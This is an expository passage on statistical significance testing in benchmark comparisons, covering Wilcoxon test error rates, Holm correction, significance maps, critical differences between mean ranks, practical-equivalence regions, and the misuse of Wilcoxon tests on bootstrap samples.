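Much of the evidence on the test's error rates comes from research on search engines, where each test case is a search request, called a topic, and the score reflects how well a system's results answer it. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, compared five paired tests on simulated scores. They fitted statistical models to the results of pairs of real systems from TREC, a long-running evaluation of search technology. They then gave both systems in each pair the same score distribution, and so the same true mean, and simulated scores for 25, 50 or 100 topics. Any significant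 difference was therefore a false positive. They repeated this about 1.7 million times for each metric and number of topics.

With 50 topics and a 5% threshold, the t-test and the permutation test produced false positives 5% of the time. A bootstrap test did so 5.9% of the time when two-sided and 5.4% when one-sided. The Wilcoxon and sign tests generally exceeded 5%, and the excess grew with the number of topics. The Wilcoxon test did better on a metric that counts relevant documents among the first ten results, for which the differences are nearly symmetric. It also detected real differences slightly more often than the t-test on some metrics, but Urbano and colleagues concluded that this did not make up for its false positives.

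They also counted significant results that favoured the worse system. With 50 topics and a true difference of 0.01 in average precision (which runs from 0 to 1), the t-test found a significant difference in 9.5% of comparisons, and about 7% of those favoured the worse system. The Wilcoxon test made more of these errors. When two methods are close, the worse one can therefore appear significantly better.

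Urbano (2026) attributes the excess false positives to skewed differences. Urbano measured the differences between 53,703 pairs of TREC systems and found much more asymmetry than symmetric data would produce by chance. Urbano then simulated differences with a true mean of zero and varying skewness, a measure of asymmetry that is zero for a symmetric distribution. The table shows how often the Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

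| Skewness | 50 cases | 500 cases | 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (about the median in the TREC data) | 6.1% | 15.6% | 84.1% |
| 1.0 (about the 75th percentile) | 9.2% | 45.2% | 100% |
| 1.5 (about the 90th percentile) | 14.1% | 75.7% | 100% |

The t-test's error rate stayed between 5.0% and 5.8% in all nine settings. The Wilcoxon test's error rate rises with more data because the pseudomedian of a skewed distribution with mean zero is not zero, and a larger sample makes this easier to detect. When the differences were symmetric, extreme values and coarse scores did not cause this problem, and the Wilcoxon test's error rate stayed close to 5% with 50 or more cases.

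*Inference at Scale* (Ihemelandu and Ekstrand, 2023) found the same trend on simulated data from recommender systems and a large search benchmark, with samples of 25 to 20,000. The Wilcoxon test's error rate was close to the intended level in small samples and above it in large ones. But *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Parapar, Losada and colleagues, 2020) found that the Wilcoxon and sign tests had more power than the t-test and acceptable false positive rates. Urbano suggests that the disagreement comes from how Parapar and colleagues simulated equal systems. They generated both systems' results from the same model, which makes the differences symmetric by construction.

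If this explanation is right, the two sides disagree mainly about what should count as a false positive. The test keeps its error rate if two methods are interchangeable, but not if they only have the same mean. Someone who wants to know which method does better on a typical case may regard the extra rejections as correct, but they are errors for a benchmark that ranks methods by mean score. In medical segmentation, an occasional total failure can easily skew the differences, so Urbano's warning probably applies there too.

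### Correcting for the number of pairs

All these error rates are for a single pair of methods. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons*, note that much of the research on test reliability has dealt with this case. Ranking k methods by testing every pair in both directions takes k(k − 1) tests, or 156 for 13 methods and 342 for 19. If all 19 methods were equally good, running each test at the 5% level would produce about 17 false wins on average.

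The Holm correction limits the probability of even one false positive among all the tests to 5%. It works as follows for m tests:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That result and all later ones are not significant.

Demšar gives an example with three comparisons, whose p-values are 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607. Holm's thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two are significant. The simpler Bonferroni correction uses 0.05/3 for every test and would find only the first significant. Holm's correction needs no assumption about how the tests depend on each other, which is useful here because tests that involve the same method reuse its scores.

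Some papers report corrected p-values instead of changing the thresholds. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares five set-ups of a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, using ratings from 1 to 5 on 585 questions. It tests each of the ten pairs once and gives Holm-corrected p-values that readers can compare directly with 0.05.

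The correction makes the significance of a win depend on how many methods are compared. The raw p-value for A against B uses only those two methods' scores, so, unlike a mean rank, it stays the same when other methods are added, but its threshold changes. If the smallest p-value is 0.002, it is significant among five methods, where the first threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025, but not among 13, where the first threshold is 0.05/156 = 0.00032.

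Correcting over ordered pairs is also stricter than necessary. Two methods can't both be significantly better than each other, so Holm's procedure never gets past the first half of the list. With 19 methods, the threshold starts at 0.00015 and never rises above 0.05/172, or 0.00029. Two-sided tests on the 171 unordered pairs start from an equally strict threshold, but it can rise to 0.05 as more pairs prove significant.

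Urbano stresses that corrections of this kind assume that the p-values are valid, so false positives caused by skewed differences can remain after correction.

### The smallest possible p-value

The smallest exact p-value a one-sided signed-rank test on n cases can give is 1/2ⁿ, when one method wins every case. After correction for many pairs, even this p-value may not be significant. The table shows the smallest number of cases at which a result can pass Holm's first threshold.

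| Methods | Ordered pairs | First threshold | Fewest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.0083 | 7 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.0025 | 9 |
| 7 | 42 | 0.0012 | 10 |
| 13 | 156 | 0.00032 | 12 |
| 19 | 342 | 0.00015 | 13 |

In the five-case table at the start of this article, A beat C on every case, which gives p = 1/32, or 0.031, the smallest p-value possible in a one-sided test on five cases. That was significant without correction, but no result on five cases could be significant after Holm's correction over six ordered pairs. Urbano's two-sided Wilcoxon tests almost never rejected anything with five cases because their smallest possible p-value was 2/32, or 0.0625.

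Wiesenfarth and colleagues analysed a medical competition with 19 algorithms, in which one task had only ten test cases. With ten cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1024, or 0.00098, more than six times the first threshold for 342 tests. After the correction, no algorithm could have been significantly better than another, even if it won on all ten cases, so the absence of significant results gives no information about the algorithms. Their bootstrap results, which were based on uncorrected tests, suggested that some differences were real, because the last four algorithms were fairly clearly separated from the rest, but ten cases are too few to trust the bootstrap either.

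Very large test sets cause the opposite problem. Ihemelandu and Ekstrand found that, with thousands of cases, every test they tried readily detected extremely small differences. They recommend reporting the size of the difference along with the p-value.

### Reading a significance map

A significance map shows the results of all these tests in one grid. In challengeR's version, both axes list the methods in ranked order. A yellow cell means the method on the horizontal axis is significantly better than the one on the vertical axis, by a one-sided Wilcoxon test at the 5% level with Holm's correction. A blue cell means the test did not establish this. The yellow cells in a method's column are its significant wins, and those in its row are its significant losses.

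The two artificial competitions from the previous section show the extremes. In the ideal one, every algorithm beats all those ranked below it on all 50 cases, so the p-value for each of these comparisons is 1/2⁵⁰. The map is yellow above the diagonal and blue below it. In the random competition, the whole map is blue. Holm's correction should produce this result in at least 95% of competitions between identical algorithms, if the individual tests are sound.

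Most real maps lie between these extremes. Blue patches near the diagonal mark neighbours in the ranking that the data do not separate. A yellow cell below the diagonal means that a method significantly beats one ranked above it. A later section explains this conflict.

*Manekko*, for example, compares seven models on its pooled scans. It draws four maps, one for each combination of two metrics and two ways of training, and its own model significantly beats the other six in every map. The pool contains hundreds of scans, so the minimum p-value is low enough to allow significance. But these wins can be small and need not hold on every data set. When the researchers retrained each entire model for the task, their model's Dice score averaged 73.1% over the 15 data sets, against 72.6% for the next-best model. Their model scored lower than that one on five data sets and the same on one.

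Blue cells are easy to misread as evidence of equality. Rajabinasab and colleagues say the standard procedure is to call two methods "statistically similar" if the corrected test finds no winner. Wiesenfarth and colleagues warn against this conclusion because there may simply be too few test cases to detect a difference. In the vessel example, a p-value of 0.104 for Dice does not show that the new method and U-Net are equally good. The new method won on 17 of the 26 images, which is weak evidence in its favour.

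Blue cells also do not sort methods into groups of equals. A may be significantly better than C even though neither differs significantly from B. Demšar describes a similar case, in which one version of a learner was significantly worse than two others and a fourth did not differ significantly from any of the three. Demšar considers it nonsense to say that the fourth belongs to both the better and the worse group, and says instead that the data are insufficient to place it.

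Demšar also objects to counting only significant wins. Suppose algorithm A scores higher than B on each of a thousand data sets, but never significantly. Luck could explain any one of those results but not all thousand, yet A's count of significant wins would be zero.

### Wins that run in a circle

A significance map may also contradict every possible ranking. *Ranks and Pseudo-Ranks* (Brunner, Konietschke and colleagues, 2018) describes three six-sided dice, the first numbered 9, 16, 17, 20, 21 and 22. The first die beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 7/12. All three dice have the same mean, 17.5.

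The dice fall independently, whereas methods in a benchmark face the same cases, but paired scores can produce a circle too. Suppose a test set contains 200 scans of each of three kinds, and three methods get these Dice scores:

| Kind of scan | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

A beats B by 0.20 on 200 scans and loses by 0.10 on the other 400. The 200 larger differences take the highest ranks, so A's rank sum is 100,100 against 80,200 for B, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.007. By the same calculation, B beats C and C beats A, both with p = 0.007. All three results remain significant after Holm's correction for six tests, whose first threshold is 0.0083. Any ranking of A, B and C therefore contradicts at least one of these results. All three methods have a mean score of 0.80 and a mean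 rank of 2. Sign tests also produce a cycle, but in the opposite direction, because B beats A on 400 of the 600 scans.

The circle is possible because the pseudomedian of A − B is not the difference between a score for A and a score for B. The mean of A − B is such a difference, so the mean of A − B plus the mean of B − C equals the mean of A − C. If A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C by mean score, A must therefore be ahead of C. Right-or-wrong scores can't produce a circle either, because A's wins over B minus its losses to B equals A's number of correct answers minus B's.

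## When is a difference in rank too small to mean anything?

A difference in rank may mean nothing for three reasons. The score gap behind it may be no larger than chance would produce. The gap may be real but too small for any user to care about. Or many methods may have such similar scores that a tiny gap can shift a method's rank by several places. A significance test addresses only the first reason, so even when a larger test set shows that a gap is real, the gap may still be too small to matter.

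### Gaps within sampling noise

Suppose classifiers A and B label the same 1,000 images. Both are right on 800 and both are wrong on 130. Only A is right on another 40, and only B is right on the remaining 30. A's accuracy is therefore 84% and B's is 83%.

To find the noise in this gap, score each image +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The mean of these scores is the gap. Its standard error, called the paired standard error because both classifiers face the same images, depends on the gap g, the number of images n, and the share D of images on which exactly one classifier is right:

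SE = √((D − g²)/n) = √((0.07 − 0.0001)/1,000) = 0.0084, or 0.84 points.

The gap is about 1.2 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.12 (0.14 by the exact sign test). A 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from −0.6 to 2.6 points, so B might be slightly better, or A might be better by a useful margin.

A test set of this size had little chance of settling the matter. If A's true lead were exactly one point, only about a third of such test sets would produce a significant result. The number of images needed for an 80% chance is

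n = (1.64 + 0.84)² × (D − g²)/g²,

where 1.64 is the number of standard errors that a one-sided test at the 5% level requires, and 0.84 is the extra margin that raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%. For this example, n is about 4,300. The table gives the number for other gaps and rates of disagreement.

| True gap | 4% disagreement | 7% disagreement | 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 9,900 | 17,300 | 49,500 |
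| 1 point | 2,500 | 4,300 | 12,400 |
| 2 points | 610 | 1,100 | 3,100 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of images needed to detect it. Comparing two versions of one model takes far fewer images than comparing two unrelated models with the same gap, because the two versions tend to make the same mistakes. Correcting for many comparisons raises the number. With 13 methods, Holm's first threshold is 0.00032, which raises the critical value from 1.64 to 3.41, and detecting the one-point gap then takes about 12,700 images.

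Anyone planning a test set should put the smallest gap that would matter into this formula, rather than the gap from an earlier leaderboard. The leader's observed margin is probably inflated by luck, so using it would make the test set too small.

### Why separate confidence intervals mislead

A common shortcut is to give each method its own confidence interval and check whether the intervals overlap. The 95% intervals in the example, 81.7% to 86.3% for A and 80.7% to 85.3% for B, mostly overlap.

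Now suppose instead that only A had been right on 11 images, only B on one, and both on 829. The accuracies would still be 84% and 83%, so the two intervals would be the same. But the paired standard error would fall to 0.34 points, and the exact one-sided p-value would be 0.003. Separate intervals can't distinguish the two cases because they don't account for how often the classifiers fail on the same images.

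Checking whether the intervals overlap is also a very strict test. At these accuracies, they would separate only if the gap reached about 4.6 points, whereas a gap of about 1.4 points would be significant in a one-sided paired test with 7% disagreement. Overlap therefore shows very little about whether a difference is significant. If the intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant, at least before correction for multiple comparisons, because the standard error of a gap can't exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors.

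### The critical difference between mean ranks

When each row of the table is a whole data set, researchers often compare mean ranks instead of scores. They usually begin with the Friedman test, which checks whether the mean ranks of all the methods differ by more than chance would explain. Its null hypothesis is that the methods are equivalent, so that every order is equally likely on each data set and every method has an expected mean rank of (k + 1)/2. For k methods, N data sets and mean ranks R₁ to Rₖ, the test statistic is

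χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × (R₁² + … + Rₖ² − k(k + 1)²/4).

The Friedman statistic is zero when all the mean ranks are equal and grows as they spread out. Demšar works through an example with four versions of the decision-tree learner C4.5 on 14 data sets. Their mean ranks of 1.964, 2.000, 2.893 and 3.143 give χ² = 9.28. With four methods, the 5% threshold is 7.81, so the test rejects the hypothesis that all four versions are equivalent, but it does not identify which ones differ.

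The usual next step is the Nemenyi test, which calls two methods significantly different if their mean ranks differ by at least the critical difference:

CD = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N)).

The square root is the standard error of the difference between two mean ranks. On one data set, if all orders of the k methods are equally likely, each rank has variance (k² − 1)/12 and any two ranks have covariance −(k + 1)/12. The difference between two ranks therefore has variance k(k + 1)/6, and averaging over N data sets divides this by N. The factor q adjusts for the number of pairs compared. At the 5% level it is 1.960 for two methods, 2.569 for four, 2.949 for seven and 3.164 for ten.

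For the four versions of C4.5, the critical difference is 2.569 × √(20/84), or 1.25. The best and worst versions differ by only 1.18 in average rank, so the Nemenyi test finds no significant pair, even though the Friedman test found a difference among the four. Demšar attributes such conflicts to the lower power of the pairwise test.

The result also depends on which comparisons the researcher planned. If the researcher planned only to test whether each tuned version improves on the default, there are three comparisons instead of six. The critical difference then falls to 1.16, and the best version is significantly better than the default.

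A chemistry study, *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (Prastalo and Jablonka, 2026), shows how wide a critical difference can be. It compares seven ways of training a classifier on nine data sets and ranks the methods by class-flip rate (lower is better). This is the share of test molecules whose predicted label changes when the classifier is retrained on a different bootstrap sample of the training data.

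| Training method | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| Twin-bootstrap (two networks trained to agree) | 1.44 |
| Bagging, five networks | 1.67 |
| Bagging, two networks | 2.89 |
| Stochastic weight averaging | 4.94 |
| Deep ensemble | 5.17 |
| Ordinary training, one network | 5.78 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 6.11 |

The critical difference is 2.949 × √(56/54), or 3.0 ranks, which is half the distance between the best and worst possible mean ranks. The mean ranks of the top two methods differ by 0.22. If that gap stayed the same, it would take almost 1,700 data sets to be significant.

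Prastalo and Jablonka conclude that twin-bootstrap, their own proposal, matches five-network bagging in mean rank with less than half the compute. The compute comparison is useful, but a gap in mean rank below the critical difference does not show that two methods perform equally well. The two methods' results on individual data sets were quite different, with twin-bootstrap having the lower flip rate on six of the nine, by up to 4.0 percentage points, and bagging on the other three, by up to 5.7.

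A consistent advantage can also fall short of the critical difference. Two-network bagging had a lower flip rate than ordinary training on all nine data sets, by 2.0 to 6.0 points, yet their mean ranks differ by 2.89, just under the critical difference of 3.0. For a single comparison planned in advance, nine wins out of nine would give a one-sided p-value of 1/512, or 0.002. The Wilcoxon test with Holm's correction would also miss this advantage, because with seven methods it needs at least ten data sets before any result can be significant.

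The formula for the critical difference also assumes that no two methods tie, so it is far too cautious when researchers rank methods on single test cases scored right or wrong, where ties are common. For the two classifiers on 1,000 images, the critical difference is 1.96 × √(6/6,000), or 0.062, which corresponds to an accuracy gap of 6.2 points. With 7% disagreement, a two-sided paired test needs a gap of only about 1.6 points. Methods outside the pair can also change the result of a mean-ranks test, as a later section explains.

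### Real gaps that are too small to matter

Demšar and his colleagues later argued against significance tests of this kind in *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani et al., 2017). They said that two different classifiers practically never have exactly the same accuracy, so the null hypothesis of equality is known to be false before the experiment begins. With enough data, a test will reject it however small the gap is. They proposed fixing in advance a range of gaps too small to matter, called the region of practical equivalence, and used one percentage point in either direction for classifiers.

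Their Bayesian method combines the data with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each gap was beforehand. This produces a posterior distribution, which gives the probability that the true gap lies in any given range. From it they calculate the probability that A is better by more than a point, that B is better by more than a point, and that the two are practically equivalent. If one of these exceeds 95%, they accept that conclusion. Otherwise they leave the comparison undecided.

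If all gaps between the two classifiers were equally plausible before the test on 1,000 images, the posterior distribution of A's lead over B is approximately normal, with a mean of 1.0 points and a standard deviation of 0.84. The probability that A is better by more than a point is 50%, and the probability that B is better by more than a point is about 1%. The remaining 49% is the probability that the two are practically equivalent, so the comparison is undecided.

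Suppose the gap were half a point on a test set of 20,000 images, again with 7% disagreement. The one-sided p-value would be 0.004, so A would almost certainly be better than B. But the probability of practical equivalence would be 99.6%, so the difference would almost certainly be too small to matter.

Benavoli and colleagues applied the approach to five classifiers on 54 data sets, which gives ten pairs of classifiers and 540 comparisons. They measured accuracy by cross-validation, which repeatedly splits each data set into training and test parts, and allowed for the overlap between the training parts. The table compares their conclusions with those of a conventional t-test.

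| Result of the t-test | Practically different | Practically equivalent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant (199 comparisons) | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant (341 comparisons) | 0 | 74 | 267 |

Only 71% of the significant differences were clearly large enough to matter. In one of the six contradictory cases, two classifiers differed by 0.2 points on a hepatitis data set. The p-value was 0.048, but nearly all of the posterior distribution lay within one point of zero.

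The Bayesian method found two classifiers equivalent 80 times, a conclusion that a t-test can never establish, though about half of those findings came from a single pair, the decision-tree learner J48 and a close variant of it. Across all 54 data sets, the Wilcoxon test found a significant difference between these two (p < 0.001), but the Bayesian version of the test put the probability of practical equivalence at 100%, so the p-value alone would be quite misleading.

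The weakness of this approach is that someone has to choose the width of the region. Demsar, Benavoli and Corani (2018) leave this to the user in their software for these tests, and give a difference of less than 0.5 in classification accuracy as an example. In the 1,000-image comparison, the probability of practical equivalence is 24% with a region of half a point, 49% with one point and 88% with two, so researchers who choose the width after seeing the scores can get almost any answer they want. A fixed width is also a larger share of the errors when accuracy is higher. One point is a sixteenth of the errors at 84% accuracy and half of them at 98%.

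How confident we can be that one classifier is better may also depend on the statistical model. Benavoli and colleagues used two Bayesian tests to compare J48 with AODE, a refinement of the naive Bayes classifier. The first test uses only the mean difference on each data set. It gave a 91% probability that the most likely outcome on a new data set is for AODE to be better by more than a point. The second test, which also accounts for how much the results vary within each data set, gave 46%, with 51% for practical equivalence. They prefer the second test because it uses more of the information.

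Benavoli and colleagues do not correct for multiple comparisons, and rely on the region of practical equivalence to reduce false alarms. This works less well on small test sets. Suppose we compare 13 equally accurate classifiers in pairs, with each pair disagreeing on 7% of images, a region of one point and a flat prior. With 1,000 images, the 95% rule would produce an average of about 0.4 false wins across the 156 ordered pairs. With 200 images, it would produce about 2.3, because the noise is then larger than the region.

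Much of the benefit comes from fixing a region in advance, which doesn't require Bayesian statistics. With the prior that Benavoli and colleagues use for single data sets, the probability that one classifier is better numerically equals one minus a one-sided p-value. A researcher can instead compare a conventional confidence interval for the gap with the same region. If the interval lies entirely inside the region, the methods are practically equivalent, and if it lies entirely outside, the difference is large enough to matter. In the 1,000-image example, the interval of −0.6 to 2.6 points lies only partly inside, so the comparison is again undecided.

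### Crowded rankings

Systems several places apart may have nearly the same score. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* reports on a contest, held in four languages, that ranked systems for finding errors in image descriptions. The main score measures how closely the errors a system marks agree with those marked by human annotators, including the type of error. In the Chinese ranking, only 0.003 separated 16th place (0.309) from 19th (0.306), while 0.039 separated 9th place (0.415) from 10th (0.376). A gain of 0.004 would have moved the 19th system up three places.

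Crowding also makes rank differences grow as a contest attracts more entrants. If ten teams submit slight variations of one model and all score between A and B, B drops ten places even though its score and A's stay the same. Readers who see only the ranks can't tell that the gap in scores hasn't changed. One remedy, described in a later section, is to report tiers, which are groups of methods whose order the data do not settle.

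The organisers also compare each system with the one below it, in a column headed "P(> next)". This is the share of bootstrap samples in which the lower system wins, although their text describes it the other way round. The table captions define it correctly, and the values fall as the gaps grow. The value is 0.45 for the first two English systems, which are 0.008 apart, and 0.32 for the third and fourth, which are 0.029 apart.

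Read correctly, the column shows that each of the top five English systems beat the next one in 55% to 68% of bootstrap samples, not 32% to 45%. Even these figures probably understate the ranking's stability, because the bootstrap samples seem to have been much smaller than the test set.

The evidence for this comes from the baseline, a system that never marks an error. It scores 1 on items with no annotated errors and 0 on all others, so its mean score is the share of items without errors, which is 0.155 in English. Resampling all 1,201 English items should give a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.18. The organisers report 0.03 to 0.30, which is what samples of about 30 items would give.

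If the samples had only 30 items, the reported intervals describe how the systems would rank on a test of that size. The leading English system's interval, from 1st to 10th place, is then far too wide for a test of 1,201 items. The organisers also report that the Chinese ranking is more stable than the English one, and suggest that chance matters more when scores are low. But the baseline's interval in Chinese, 0.15 to 0.37, is consistent with samples of about 60 items, so the larger samples may explain part of the difference in stability.

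The gap between two systems, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size, so going from 30 items to 1,201 multiplies it by about 6.3. With this rough correction, the leading English system would beat the second in roughly 80% of samples instead of 55%, so first place would remain uncertain. The third system would beat the fourth in more than 99% of samples instead of 68%, so that gap would be very unlikely to be noise.

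## What does the Wilcoxon test mean when it is run on bootstrap samples?

A set-level metric such as the AUC gives only one difference between two methods on the whole test set, so there is nothing for the Wilcoxon test to rank. Some researchers therefore draw a few hundred bootstrap samples from the test set, compute the metric for both methods on each sample, and run the Wilcoxon test on the differences, as if each sample were a separate observation. The p-values tend to be very small, but they are hardly evidence that the order of the methods would hold on new test cases.

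### A benchmark of confidence scores

The benchmark by Traub and colleagues is a good example because their paper sets out every step. The benchmark compares confidence scores for classifiers that may decline to answer. A confidence scoring function gives each prediction a number, and the classifier answers only if that number reaches a chosen threshold. The share of cases it answers is called the coverage. A good scoring function gives wrong predictions the lowest numbers, so the classifier declines those first.

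Suppose such a classifier answers the 50 of 100 cases on which it is most confident, and gets two wrong. The selective risk is the error rate among the answered cases, 2/50 or 4%. The generalised risk is the share of all cases that the classifier both answers and gets wrong, 2/100 or 2%. AURC averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage, and AUGRC does the same for the generalised risk. Both are set-level metrics, and lower is better.

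Traub and colleagues proposed AUGRC because they think AURC gives far too much weight to errors made with high confidence. In a list of ten predictions ordered from most to least confident, with one error, moving the error from first place to second lowers AURC by 0.10 and AUGRC by 0.01. Moving it from ninth place to tenth lowers both by about 0.01.

To see whether the choice of metric matters, they compared 13 confidence scoring functions on six image data sets, including photographs of house numbers (SVHN), small pictures of everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and slides of tissue (CAMELYON-17-Wilds). For each data set, they ordered the methods by mean rank over 500 bootstrap samples, after averaging each method's metric over several training runs, usually five. They then ran a one-sided Wilcoxon test on the bootstrap samples for every ordered pair of methods, with a Holm correction over the 156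 tests for each metric and data set, and drew the results as significance maps. The maps resemble those of challengeR, except that the paired observations in challengeR's maps are test cases rather than bootstrap samples.

The top three methods changed with the metric on five of the six data sets. Traub and colleagues read the significance maps as showing stable rankings under each metric, except for a few neighbouring methods whose order conflicts with the test, which the next section explains. They took this stability as a sign that the changes come from the difference between the metrics rather than variability in the test data.

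### The number of bootstrap samples is not a sample size

All 500 samples come from the same test set. Drawing 5,000 would add computing time but no new images or labels (500 samples take about three hours on one processor core). But the Wilcoxon test uses the number of samples as its sample size, so an analyst can make almost any gap significant by drawing more of them. The author's own calculation below shows how small a gap can be significant.

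As before, let D be the gap between two methods on the real test set and s its paired standard error. The gaps in the bootstrap samples are approximately normal, with mean D and standard deviation s. The Wilcoxon test in effect averages these gaps in pairs and checks whether clearly more than half of the averages are positive. The average of two gaps is positive with probability Φ(√2 · D/s). If D were zero, the fraction of positive averages among B samples would vary around one half with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3B). The test is therefore significant, roughly, when

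Φ(√2 · D/s) − 1/2 > z/√(3B),

which for small gaps simplifies to

D/s > 1.02 · z/√B.

Here z is 1.64 for a one-sided test at the 5% level and 3.41 for Holm's first and strictest threshold among 156 tests. The table gives the smallest significant gap, in standard errors, and the corresponding bootstrap share. The last column gives the chance of finding one of two equally good methods significantly better.

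| Bootstrap samples | Threshold | Smallest significant gap | Bootstrap share | Equal methods called different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.17 | 57% | 87% |
| 100 | Holm | 0.36 | 64% | 72% |
| 500 | 5% | 0.075 | 53% | 94% |
| 500 | Holm | 0.16 | 56% | 87% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 0.024 | 51% | 98% |
| 5,000 | Holm | 0.05 | 52% | 96% |

An ordinary paired test at the 5% level requires a gap of 1.64 standard errors between two methods, which corresponds to one method beating the other in 95% of bootstrap samples. A Wilcoxon test run on 500 bootstrap samples gives a significant result at the same level when one method wins in only 53% of them.

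The last column follows from D/s being a standard normal variable when two methods are equally good. Such a variable lies more than 0.075 from zero 94% of the time, so one of the two one-sided tests will almost always be significant. With valid 5% tests, this would happen 10% of the time. The Holm correction helps little because it assumes valid p-values. Thirteen equally good methods make 78 pairs, and on average at least 68 of them would be significant even at Holm's strictest threshold.

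In the random competition described earlier, the usual test on the 50 cases correctly leaves the whole significance map blue. A Wilcoxon test on 500 bootstrap samples would be expected to separate about nine of the ten pairs, so the map would look much like the one for a clear order.

For the two classifiers on 1,000 images in the previous section, the one-sided p-value was about 0.12. A Wilcoxon test on 500 bootstrap samples of the same images would typically give a p-value below 10⁻⁶⁰.

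### Published warnings and defences

Criticism of this exact practice is hard to find, but Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix (2014) examined a closely related one in *Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples*, where researchers draw one bootstrap sample and test it as though it were the original data. Their main example is the Z-test, which compares a mean with a fixed value when the variance is known. Under the null hypothesis, the test statistic should have a variance of 1. On a bootstrap sample the variance is 2, because the chance error of the original data and the chance error of the redraw add up. A simulation with 500,000 repetitions gave a variance of 2.001. With the variance doubled, a one-sided test at a nominal 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis 12% of the time, and a two-sided test does so 17% of the time.

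They explain that this happens because a null hypothesis that is true in the population is never exactly true in the observed data. The bootstrap resamples those data, so it draws from a distribution in which the null hypothesis does not hold exactly.

The same reasoning covers a test across many bootstrap samples (this extension is the author's). If the two methods are equally good and we apply a Z-test to the gaps in B bootstrap samples, the statistic is √B · D/s plus a standard normal error from the resampling, so its variance is B + 1. With one sample the variance is 2, as Janitza and colleagues found. With 500 samples it is 501, of which 500 comes from chance variation in the original test set. Dividing the statistic by √(B + 1) would restore the correct variance, but when B is large the result is almost exactly D/s. The corrected test is then essentially the ordinary paired test on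 the original data, and the bootstrap samples only provide an estimate of s.

Banerjee, Andrews and Kummerfeld (2025), in *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques*, found the single-sample fault in software that searches for causal relations in data. They generated pairs of unrelated variables, drew bootstrap samples and ran likelihood ratio tests, which compare how well a model fits with and without a link between the variables. The p-values should have been uniform between 0 and 1 but were not. They became uniform when the researchers replaced the number of rows, n, with an effective sample size of about n/2 to account for repeated rows.

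Bootstrap samples are independent only once the original data are given, so they all share the sampling error in those data. A test that treats them as independent observations ignores this error, which is the largest source. Some researchers nevertheless use bootstrap samples as stand-ins for new data. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) creates training and test sets this way and describes the process as simulating independent draws from the true distribution. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much performance varies between data sets, which is the paper's main purpose. The paper also prefers the bootstrap to cross-validation partly because the analyst can freely choose the sample size for a statistical test, but additional bootstrap samples would still share the same sampling error.

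*A Robust Ensemble Approach to Learn From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2014), a paper on learning from partly labelled data, compares two classifiers with a Wilcoxon test over 20 repetitions of each experiment. It notes that more repetitions would yield more significant results, but argues that the additional improvements would be too small to matter in practice because large ones are already significant. That may be true, but it means that the number of significant wins depends on the number of repetitions.

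*Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* gives the fullest justification for testing across bootstrap samples. It compares models that detect eye diseases in retinal photographs, using 100 bootstrap samples of each test set and a two-sided Wilcoxon test on the 100 pairs of AUC values. It argues that a model that beats another in all or a great many of the samples is better, even if its lead is small compared with the variation between samples. It adds that separate confidence intervals would hide this because both models' scores rise and fall together from sample to sample.

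Both points are sound, and they are the reasons for pairing the draws. However, the Wilcoxon test does not require a win in "a great many" samples. With 100 samples, about 58 wins are enough for significance in a two-sided test at the 5% level, and one of two equally good models would win that many about 84% of the time. In one comparison of two models on nine eye conditions, the paper counts five significant wins for one and four for the other, so every condition has a significant winner. This could reflect nine real differences, but we would expect seven or eight significant wins even if the models were equally good on every condition.

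### What the significance maps do show

A Wilcoxon test on bootstrap samples can validly show only whether the averages would come out in the same order if someone drew another 500 samples from the same test set. A filled cell in one of these maps means that they very probably would. This is useful when a study can run only a few draws, but it concerns the precision of the simulation. With enough draws, one of the two cells for every pair of methods fills up, unless the two methods tie exactly on the original data.

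*Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025), which studies how results depend on random data splits, describes the framework in which a Wilcoxon test on bootstrap samples makes sense. The data are fixed, the number of repetitions grows without limit, and each repetition counts as an independent observation. The paper favors a framework in which the sample grows too, and uses repetitions to check whether two researchers with the same data would reach the same p-value. *Design and evaluation of an agent-based digital-twin-inspired simulation for metacognition research*, a simulation study of how students learn, gives a caution that also applies here. It runs its model 50 times and says to treat the p-values as a measure of robustness to the random starting conditions, not of variability in any population of students.

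In *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, White, Rassweiler and colleagues object that a modeller can get a tiny p-value for an effect of any size by running the simulation enough times. They also object that the null hypothesis is known to be false from the start, since the modeller has changed a parameter. Both objections apply to Wilcoxon tests on bootstrap samples, because an analyst can always draw more samples and can see from the original test set that the two scores differ before running any test.

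The maps also leave out differences between training runs. Traub and colleagues averaged each method's metric over the same few runs in every bootstrap sample, so a lucky run would help its method in all 500 samples. One data set, BREEDS, had only two runs.

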